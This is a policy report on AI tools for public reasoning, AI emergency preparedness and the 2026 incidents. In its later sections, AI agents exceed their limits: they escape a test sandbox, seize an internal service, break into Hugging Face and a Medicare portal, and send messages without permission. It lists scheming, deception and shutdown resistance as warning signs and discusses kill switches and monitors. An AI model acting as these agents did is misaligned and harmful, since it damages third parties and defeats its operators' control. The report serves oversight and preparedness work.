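If a reliability tracker made politicians lie less, everyone would benefit, including people who never paid for it. The company that built it couldn't charge for most of that benefit, so it would have to sell something else. Forethought suggests assessing executives' statements for investors, who would pay. But an investor who learns that an executive exaggerates can profit only while other people don't know, and so would want the ratings kept private. The executive would then face little public pressure to be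 honest.

Ordinary readers may want more than accuracy from these tools. A subscriber to a partisan newspaper might enjoy a tool that found fault with the other side, but cancel one that pointed out a favourite columnist's errors. Forethought accepts that most people won't look for these tools themselves. It suggests building them into social networks and browsers, or giving them to experts whose work reaches everyone, much as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never see the data. Community Notes was able to grow partly because X already had an audience.

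It is also hard to show that a tool works. Context notes have an obvious measure, whether people with different views find them helpful, and this may be why AI notes have advanced faster than the other ideas. But notes that people find helpful don't necessarily make the public better informed. A highlighter might make readers more careful or merely more cynical, and in either case they would say they trusted the news less. Without an agreed measure, funders can't tell whether a project is good or just makes an attractive demonstration.

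### Who has worked on them

The number of AI writers on X roughly indicates how many people are building these tools. According to Miller and colleagues, 65 accounts started the qualification process, 32 submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active. Several of these accounts belong to the Community Writer, so the number of independent teams is smaller.

Manifund, a funding platform, and Elicit, which makes AI research tools, held a hackathon on AI for epistemics with about 40 participants. Judges assessed nine projects, and three winners shared $10,000. One team built a browser extension that suggests forecasting questions about the news story on the screen. Another used AI to check 100 published papers for errors serious enough to justify retraction. The organisers said that building tools had become easy, but that it was hard to tell whether a tool improved anyone's thinking.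 The people working on these tools seem to be another small group, since seven of the 19 people whom Forethought thanks in its design sketches were at the event.

In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps start new organisations, ran a longer programme, the *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*. It offered fellows $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October, with advice from experts and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fellows worked on pilot projects in epistemics and coordination. According to a later reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects were continuing, in several cases with FLF's support, and FLF was considering more fellowships.

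Twelve weeks is long enough to find out whether an idea can work, but too short to collect 340 forecasts with known outcomes or to learn whether a politician lies less after a year of public scoring.

### What lasting staff would need

A tool that people rely on needs a maintainer because websites change their layout, developers withdraw models, and people who want to mislead learn what it misses. The Community Writer has staff who retrain its models and adjust its filters, while the person who built a hackathon project usually has another job. Two engineers could probably keep one tool running, with an editor to answer complaints from people who think their rating is wrong.

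The tool also needs a distribution partner, such as a browser company, a newspaper group or a social network. The partner brings an audience but can shut the tool down. X, for example, decides which posts an AI note writer may see and how many notes it may submit, up to 50 a day at a 10% success rate and 500 a day at 20%. A team that depended on those rules would want a written agreement and a second partner. Few programmers want to negotiate these deals, and a short fellowship leaves no time to do so.

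The evaluator should work for neither the maintainer nor the partner, since both would want a favorable result. To test Forethought's main argument directly, the evaluator could pick 400 politicians, tell a random half that a public tracker will check their statements, and secretly check a sample from both groups over the next six months. If 10% of statements are normally false, detecting a fall to 8% with 80% probability would take about 3,200 statements from each group, or 16 per politician, and more if each politician's statements tend to be alike. If AI does the first round of checking and people review the doubtful cases, a team of five could run the tool and the experiment for about $1 million a year, at the $200,000 per person assumed for the other gaps.

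## What a plan for an AI emergency has to contain

Better public reasoning would help a society over years, but officials might have only hours to respond to an AI emergency. Preparing for one reduces the harm if prevention fails. Suppose an emergency that would do $100 billion of damage has a 2% chance of happening each year, so the expected damage is $2 billion a year. Prevention that halved the chance would save an average of $1 billion a year, and so would preparation that halved the damage.

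Most proposals concentrate on loss of control, when an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the US federal government's readiness, also covers the theft of a powerful model by a foreign power and the use of a model to make biological weapons by people who get past its safeguards. Its ten recommendations include a hotline, an emergency unit, regular drills and a clearer division of duties among agencies.

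Later writers disagree about where preparedness begins. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, start from China's emergency law, which divides the work into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. They concentrate on the first two phases, and compare their approach to making buildings fire-resistant rather than adding fire escapes. They want developers to commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, thinks researchers have worked almost entirely on prevention, so he starts from the point where people have already lost control. He doesn't cover how anyone would detect the loss of control.

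### Warning signs and detection

A plan needs a list of warning signs that people have agreed on beforehand. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven kinds of behaviour to watch for:

- scheming
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
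- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- gradually drifting out of alignment

The warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in products that people use, and level 3 means a consistent pattern of them. The signs of level 4 include measurable harm and three or more of the behaviours in a single case. At level 5, controls have failed and corrections don't work.

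Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven behaviours have already appeared in experiments, academic research or real use. But the levels describe evidence without assigning anyone a task, and the report leaves concrete countermeasures to later publications. A flood warning is useful because people near the river know what to do when they hear it. An AI warning could work the same way if, for example, level 3 required a government to keep technical staff on call at night. The levels should also depend on recent incidents, since a scale based on everything ever observed could only go up.

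Detection means noticing an incident as it happens. Developers do most of this work, through tests before release and monitoring afterwards. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that independent evaluators do little to check the results. They add that models may behave differently in tests than in use, and that people can run and modify openly available models with little oversight.

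Wasil and colleagues wanted inspectors to work inside AI companies, as they do at nuclear plants, and officials to interview employees regularly. For companies that don't let anyone in, the British institute Chatham House suggests a weaker measure, in which outsiders would watch the companies' public products for unusual behaviour, much as financial regulators watch markets. This could reveal a change in a chatbot, but it would miss agents that a company uses only internally.

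A plan also needs trained people to separate real emergencies from false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10 million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000. Staff would get 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year, compared with perhaps one real emergency. They would have to dismiss most alerts within minutes and know whom to call about the rest.

### Reporting

The people who detect an incident have to tell someone who can act. Zhang and colleagues compare current reporting deadlines. California's SB 53 gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary,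 but developers who don't sign it must show that they comply with the AI Act in some other way.

The UK has been slower. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the government promised to look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the announcement included no new powers, timetable or obligations for developers. She noted that the reporting rule might apply only to victims, such as a hospital whose systems an AI agent had entered.

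A company can meet all of these deadlines for written reports and still call for help too late. Wasil and colleagues proposed at least one hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. In their main scenario, worried employees at an AI company could have warned the government but didn't know whom to contact. Somani and colleagues want official channels and legal protection for such employees. Those measures cost little and would help even if the employer had decided to say nothing.

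### Deciding that it is an emergency

Once a warning arrives, somebody must decide whether to treat it as an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Researchers also define loss of control differently. Somani and colleagues include any case where human oversight fails to constrain an AI system adequately and the consequences could be catastrophic. Gruetzemacher counts only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that broke into a hospital's computers before its developer stopped it might meet the first definition but not the second.

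*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), discusses how a crisis could lead to international cooperation and recommends emergency powers that start automatically under conditions set in advance. This would avoid an argument during the emergency about whether to use the powers, but a badly chosen condition could shut down useful services or fail to cover a new kind of incident. A safer design might automatically start only the least disruptive measures, such as calling in experts and preserving records, and leave the decision on more disruptive ones to a named person.

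Gruetzemacher suggests taking the expensive measures when the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the response would cause. That could be too late if the incident is growing. It would be better to compare the cost of the response with the damage it is expected to prevent. If there is a 10% chance that the alarm is real, closing a group of data centres at a cost of $2 billion is worthwhile when it would prevent more than $20 billion of damage in a real incident. These estimates would be rough, but officials could make them faster if they had practised.

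China has gone furthest in writing AI into its general emergency plans. Its national plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and separate guidelines define four severity levels for generative AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues caution that China's current rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes.

The UK's National Risk Register, its public list of possible emergencies, treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge. The technology ministry lists loss of control in its AI risk register instead, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). The chronic label may suit job losses or gradual disempowerment, but it is a poor fit for an event that could require a decision within hours.

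### Who commands

Britain has a clear general procedure for emergencies. *The Little Amber Book*, from the UK government, describes three tiers: local responders, a lead department, and COBR, the crisis meetings named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. Local responders keep working when the higher tiers join in. *The Amber Book*, also from the government, explains that if ministers need emergency regulations, the lead department drafts and implements them while the Cabinet Office coordinates other departments.

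It is less clear who would lead in an AI emergency. In February 2026, the government was asked in Parliament what mechanisms coordinated its preparations for loss of control. The reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), describes research by the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment research, but no coordinating mechanism.

In July the government abolished the ministry that had given this answer and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports. The AI Security Institute went to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The centre of government is now the natural place for the job, but the Cabinet Office might then have to act as both lead department and coordinator,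 roles the general procedure keeps separate.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend networks, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency coordinates disaster relief. None of them clearly has authority over the others. The Commerce Department's centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall resigned after three months, according to Capacity's *Global AI leadership shakeup*. In the EU, the European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose AI, but national governments run most emergency services and are responsible for national security.

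Whoever commands the response will need unusual powers, which could help someone seize control of a country. A president who could take over AI systems in an emergency might declare one to get exclusive access to them. Chatham House wants judicial limits and strict transparency for these powers. The powers should also expire after a few days unless a legislature renews them, and a court should be able to hear a challenge during the emergency.

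### Containment

Containment means stopping an incident from getting worse. The right response depends on whether people face an accident or an AI system working against them. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise them, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which pause activity automatically and are easy to reset, as when a stock exchange halts trading after a sudden fall. Against an AI that resists, he recommends increasingly severe steps, each authorised by more senior officials than the last and kept in force until they are confident that it has worked.

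He sorts responses into three classes:

| Class | Scale of the response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to a single facility | Some services stop |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure, such as data centres and networks | Serious economic damage |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power | Catastrophic harm, likely affecting billions of people |

The scheme shows officials what they would be giving up at each step. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear and that he doesn't explain how to tell an accident from resistance during an incident. The vocabulary could also cause trouble, because two officials who both ask for a "circuit breaker" may want different things. Chatham House uses the term for a mechanism inside a model that stops certain dangerous outputs, and uses "kill switch" for one that shuts down or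 pauses the system.

Governments may also lack the authority to order containment. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the UK government did not have the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. According to Gevao's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre wanted ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to models.

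Proposals have multiplied since then, mostly as amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in October 2026:

- Eleven MPs supported emergency powers to switch off data centres or AI systems, with regular exercises for operators, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government did not endorse the plan.
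- The government proposed letting a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier's products, as Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports.
- Ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.
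- A clause that the government proposed in October would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports.

These powers would help only if operators could carry out the orders. The MPs' amendment would require data centres to install the necessary equipment in advance. Without tested equipment, a minister with the legal power to give an order would still depend on the company's engineers.

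Leaders may also hesitate if containment would hurt the people it is meant to protect. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to make food, medicine and electricity supplies more robust, so that people could survive a shutdown. He says this is politically easier than slowing AI development. But he says no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe, so it may be harder than he suggests.

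### Informing the public and other states

During an emergency, people need to know which services to avoid, what still works and where to find reliable news. AI could make this harder. According to Alan Turing Institute research described in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026), people already use AI tools to spread false stories and incite violence after incidents such as terror attacks. The researchers want the UK to have a crisis strategy specifically for this. Officials could at least write the first public message in advance, with blanks for the details, and agree who would sign it. They would also need a way to publish it that didn't depend on the affected AI systems.

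Other governments need different information, such as where the system is running and whether a sudden shutdown is a response to an accident or the start of an attack. Chatham House recommends private channels between decision-makers, like the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It also recommends that AI safety institutes in allied countries form joint response teams, since they already test models together.

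Chatham House's best-developed idea is to draft agreements before anyone is ready to sign them. Its precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of industrial gases called hydrofluorocarbons. A draft led by the United States was ready years before countries adopted the amendment. An AI draft would fix its scope and main obligations but let governments choose which parts to use. Existing bodies would enforce it. For example, a section on financial shocks could use the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators.

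The Kigali Amendment is encouraging evidence that countries can agree quickly, but weaker evidence that they could do so in an emergency. Countries had years to discuss hydrofluorocarbons after they saw the draft, whereas an AI could be copying itself between data centres while they negotiate. A draft is therefore more likely to help in the months after an AI crisis than in its first three days. For those days, governments need short technical agreements on whom to call and what evidence to share.

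Some laws could hinder an emergency response. Proposed changes to Britain's cyber bill would restrict international information-sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The restriction may be sensible for company secrets, but if an AI system were running on servers in Brazil, British officials would need another way to share information with officials there.

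### Recovery

Recovery starts with deciding that it's safe to turn things back on. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring services too early could restart the incident if a contained system is still present. He suggests a restricted "safe mode", in which engineers can check equipment before it returns to normal use. The MPs' amendment would similarly require data centres to fix the problem and set up monitoring before they resumed.

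There is no agreed test for when an AI system is safe to restart, and the pressure to restart it would grow with each hour it stayed off. A hospital might want its system back while investigators want the same machine left untouched as evidence. The plan should therefore require that the machine's records be copied early, so that the hospital doesn't have to wait for the investigation to finish.

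Finally, a plan has to provide for learning from what happened. Under China's guidelines, providers assess their own responses. Chatham House would prefer an institution such as a stronger network of AI safety institutes to conduct the review. An outside review is better because a developer has reasons to blame a customer or call the event unforeseeable. Britain's October amendment is also meant to help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen.

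### An invented case, hour by hour

Suppose that in March 2027 an American company's AI agent obtains a password it shouldn't have and copies itself to ten servers belonging to other firms. The number of servers running copies then doubles every 12 hours.

At hour 6 the company's monitor raises an alert. An engineer stops the original agent and records the event as a fault. At hour 12 the operator of a data centre in Ireland complains about strange traffic, and the company discovers the copies, which are now on 20 servers. The company's lawyers conclude that California's 24-hour rule doesn't apply, because nobody's life seems to be in danger. New York's deadline falls at hour 84 and the EU's deadline for a serious breach at hour 132. The company decides to clean up before it tells anyone.

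At hour 14, one of its safety researchers wants to warn the government. She knows someone who tests models at the Commerce Department, but that person can't give orders to anyone.

At hour 30, appointment systems fail at hospitals in Britain and Germany because copies of the agent have been using the hospitals' computers. Each country's cybersecurity agency opens a case without knowing about the other's. If the company learns of the danger to patients at once, California's 24-hour deadline falls at hour 54, the earliest of any. At hour 36, the company recognises its agent from the hospitals' technical details and calls both governments. It can't rule out that the model it sells, which banks and other hospitals use, has the same flaw.

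By hour 48 there are copies on 160 servers, many of them in the Irish data centre, which also serves thousands of ordinary businesses. The company suspends its model at hour 50. At hour 54 a fake video that blames a foreign army spreads online. Responders remove the last known copies at hour 60. They have had to clear 320 servers, but at hour 24 they would have had to clear only 40. At hour 72 the company asks to switch its model back on.

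The table shows who could make the main decisions. "Unclear" means no body has clear authority, either because several could claim the decision or because none has a clear duty to make it.

| Hour and decision | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14: act on the researcher's warning | Unclear: the Commerce Department knows models, CISA knows networks | Unclear: the AI Security Institute knows models, the cyber centre leads on attacks | Unclear: the Commission's AI Office receives formal reports, but a night-time warning may need a national agency |
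| 30: declare an AI emergency | Unclear: the president has general emergency powers, but there is no agreed threshold for AI | Ministers can use COBR, but there is no agreed threshold for AI | Unclear: each country decides for itself |
| 36: order the company to suspend its model | Unclear: general emergency powers might apply | Unclear: new powers are only proposals | The Commission can require it under the AI Act, though perhaps not within hours |
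| 48: close the shared data centre | No authority in Ireland | No authority in Ireland | Unclear: Ireland would have to use its own powers |
| 54: give the public and other states one account | Unclear: several agencies hold part of the facts | COBR can coordinate a British account | Unclear: 27 governments may each give their own |
| 72: let the model restart | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear: the Commission supervises the model, national bodies the hospitals |

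The United States has the most practical influence over the company, but the harm appears first in Britain and Germany, and Ireland has to decide what to do about the data centre. A good plan in one country would therefore solve only part of the problem. Bodies that governments created after the AI incidents of 2026 may settle some of these questions, depending on what powers they get.

### Why nobody owns the plan

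Existing bodies already do something like each part of the plan. Cybersecurity agencies trace intrusions, civil-emergency offices look after the public, and AI institutes understand models. Each can reasonably say it has done its part, while nobody checks whether the parts fit together. In Britain, even the cyber bill moved to the culture and digital ministry after the government abolished the technology ministry, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. The government has so far rejected a single regulator, while Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, has proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute.

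Politicians also get little credit for plans. If the chance of an emergency is 2% a year, a minister who serves for two years has about a 4% chance (1 − 0.98²) of needing the plan. The plan's cost appears in this year's budget, but the benefit would probably go to a successor. An exercise can even embarrass the official who commissioned it, because a useful one exposes mistakes that the official then has to explain. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises that included a loss of control and found that participants lacked knowledge of the possible consequences.

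AI companies have mixed incentives too. A company that prepares well protects its customers, but calling for help early might cost it sales while a rival stays silent. Duties that apply to every developer would reduce that disadvantage.

### Would ordinary cyber and disaster response be enough?

Someone could object that a separate AI plan would waste scarce experts' time and add another committee in the middle of a crisis. A hospital without computers needs paper records and extra staff whatever caused the failure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already leads on cyberattacks and has a category for national emergencies. It classed 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 annual review as nationally significant, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. Even the AI proposals borrow heavily from existing cybersecurity work, and Gruetzemacher's steps closely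 follow a standard American guide to computer security incidents.

The objection is right for most incidents. If an AI agent steals data and its developer can stop it, the usual cyber team should lead. But cyber responders can remove an AI intruder from a hospital's network without knowing whether the same model will break in elsewhere. The developer may be the only one with the records and technical access needed to find out. Somani and colleagues call ordinary cyber safeguards essential but possibly insufficient.

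Disaster agencies are also used to acting on visible damage, but an AI emergency might require a costly decision while everything still appears to work. Officials would have to judge evidence about a model's behaviour, which few of them have done before. Governments should add an AI section to their existing emergency plans, with its own thresholds, experts and powers over developers. Britain has an opportunity to do this because the UK government (2026) has asked for views on its coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act, the country's main law on emergencies.

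### The posts a government would need

A duty officer would answer the hotline, decide which warnings were serious and call the right people. Staffing the post every hour of the week takes five people. They should have enough technical knowledge to question a developer's engineers, and permission to wake a minister without asking several managers first.

Technical responders would work out what the model was doing and advise on how to stop it. With a team of ten, two could always be on call if each person served one week in five. Most could work ordinary jobs at an AI institute or cyber agency between emergencies. They would need security clearance and access agreements with developers beforehand, because negotiating access during an emergency could take the whole first day.

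An exercise team of four would write scenarios, run them with companies and other governments, and check that participants fixed the faults each exercise exposed. The team should record a few numbers from each exercise, such as the minutes between the first alert and a decision. Some exercises should take place at a weekend, with the most senior person unreachable.

All of these people would report to a lead official who maintains the plan and answers for it to the legislature. During an emergency, the official would coordinate the cyber, civil-emergency and AI bodies until the head of government took over or appointed someone else. This would require a written mandate from the head of government, since agencies that normally compete for budgets may not take instructions from one another in an emergency. Including the lead official, the team would have 20 people and cost $4 million a year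 at the $200,000 per person assumed for the other gaps, even if the responders worked on nothing else.

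## How the AI incidents of 2026 were detected, reported and handled

Two incidents in 2026 tested parts of what an emergency plan has to cover. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, other agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Both did little damage compared with the emergencies planners have in mind, but people still had to notice them, report them and decide what to stop.

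### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards and was running them in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of what followed. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

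| Date | What happened | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's research network, and staff trace it to a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline and cancels the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Repairs are in place | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
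| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts them out and rebuilds the affected machines |
| 16 July | Hugging Face still doesn't know which model attacked it | It announces the intrusion, having also told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI reads about the intrusion | It asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | A third alert reaches OpenAI's staff | They start stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
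| 20 July | The two companies' evidence matches | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | – | OpenAI stops all training and use of the prototype |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate signs of trouble from routine noise. The company first tried to reconstruct the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. AI agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A government's technical responders could have the same problem with safety filters, so they should choose and test a model for this work before an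 emergency.

Hugging Face could not work out who had attacked it, and OpenAI found out almost by accident. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked the company to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them while dealing with the break-in. The two companies then realised they might be investigating the same incident.

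Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff found the test involved and let it continue. Their decision is more understandable given that people running a hacking test expect activity that looks like hacking. They needed a rule about which behaviour ends a test, whatever the test's purpose.

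OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It is now writing thresholds for raising an alarm, and says it will clarify who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. It was evidently unclear in July who held those powers, even though OpenAI was the only organisation that could stop the agents at their source.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had given the agent in the Australian case the ordinary task of collecting public data on health. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent visited three government websites in June and opened private files containing general Medicare data. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

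The Australian government did not learn of the access until September:

- **June:** the agent opens the files.
- **August:** OpenAI discovers what happened.
- **Early September:** Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
- **A week later:** OpenAI formally tells the government by writing to a public email inbox.
- **Four days after that:** Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, reports the case to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

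HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports the last step. More than two months had passed since the access before anyone in government could have ordered a halt.

A hotline of the kind Wasil and colleagues proposed would have given OpenAI a better place to report than a public inbox. It might not have made OpenAI report sooner, because the company waited about a month after its discovery even though its chief executive could get a meeting with the deputy prime minister. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before its internal investigation was complete.

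The government was slow as well, with one public agency taking four days to alert another. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between people finding a weakness in software and attackers exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is right, the alert took nearly ten times as long as attackers now need.

Other companies disclosed similar cases, often late. Google took nearly two months to say publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

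### Whom the law required the companies to tell

No federal law in the United States clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is imminent danger. But the definition is narrow, and Fischer and Presta judged at the end of November that no breakout so far had clearly met it. Illinois will share New York's 72-hour deadline from the start of 2027, but both states' definitions are essentially the same as California's, so their laws probably wouldn't have covered either of these cases.

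The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but the office considered the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, because the attack killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, and the guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents isn't binding. The investigation is the clearest example in these cases of a public body using legal powers to question a developer's account.

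OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that reporting such incidents was voluntary and that they would welcome a legal duty to do it, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. The federal police did not investigate the Medicare case because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Criminal law would be hard to apply anyway. The main American statute on hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff didn't intend the attack on Hugging Face, and an AI agent can't stand trial.

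### What worked, and what depended on goodwill

Hugging Face announced the break-in three days after it ended, before it knew who was responsible. This gave OpenAI a public incident to compare with its own evidence. But a victim can disclose only what it has noticed. Hugging Face had engineers and AI tools to detect the attack, whereas the Australian government heard about the Medicare access from the company whose agent was responsible. Even with the announcement, the attacker wouldn't have been identified if OpenAI hadn't followed up its own alert on 19 July.

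OpenAI also asked two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, to examine how its agents had behaved. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July.

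Those dates cover the attack but leave out the decision on 27 June to let the test continue and the response from 19 July onwards, the two episodes that matter most for emergency planning. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of both. OpenAI openly acknowledges several mistakes in it, but a company shouldn't be able to decide which of its decisions outsiders examine.

OpenAI also paused work without an order from any government. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July and had shut down most work with the prototype's model family by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. The search took more than a week even though OpenAI owned the models and wanted to stop them. An outside official ordering a halt would need to know what the company meant by "all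 copies" before relying on its claim to have stopped them.

The pause probably cost OpenAI much less than withdrawing a product would have. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect the availability of its products, although a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, was also involved, with reduced safeguards. The pause is therefore weak evidence that a company would suspend a model that customers pay for and could replace with a competitor's.

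A catastrophe would test many things that these incidents did not. OpenAI could end the July attack because the models ran on its own computers, but it couldn't have done the same with a stolen model running on someone else's servers. No minister had to decide whether to close a data centre that hospitals depended on, and nobody had to warn the public overnight to stop using a service. OpenAI could apologise for an intrusion that Australia's prime minister called minor, but lawyers for a company facing billions of dollars in damages might advise it to say nothing.

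This record leaves out incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents break out or what share of companies report breakouts promptly.

### The US Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists three other members: the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and the director of the government's personnel office. All four have senior jobs elsewhere, so the force has access to the president, but none of the four has AI emergencies as their main job.

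The Super Intelligence Force's charter gives it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around February 2027. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force will also review how companies report breaches and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". It can therefore coordinate agencies that already have powers, but it can't give any of them new power to make a company switch off a model.

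In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when it was supposed to fill in a practice form. The force responded by telling developers that they must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But no law clearly requires companies to report incidents, so the warning's effect depends on their wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

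Emil Michael, the Pentagon member, is designing the reporting process. In mid-October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test advanced agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also ask companies to report near misses, keep logs that can't be altered unnoticed, and strengthen their controls before restarting.

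This definition is more useful for early warning than California's because it depends on what the agent did, not on who got hurt. By 5 July, OpenAI's agents had taken control of an internal service without being told to, which would probably have met the definition. If the practices had existed and OpenAI had followed them, federal agencies could have known about the problem six days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The agencies would still have needed people who could recognise its importance, which OpenAI's own incident leaders had missed.

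Reporting still depended on the companies in November. When the task force met on the 12th, Michael described progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how operators of banks, power grids and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire the following month. The Justice Department has its own task force, but Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* describes its job as stopping foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI. That remit doesn't easily cover agents that break out on their own.

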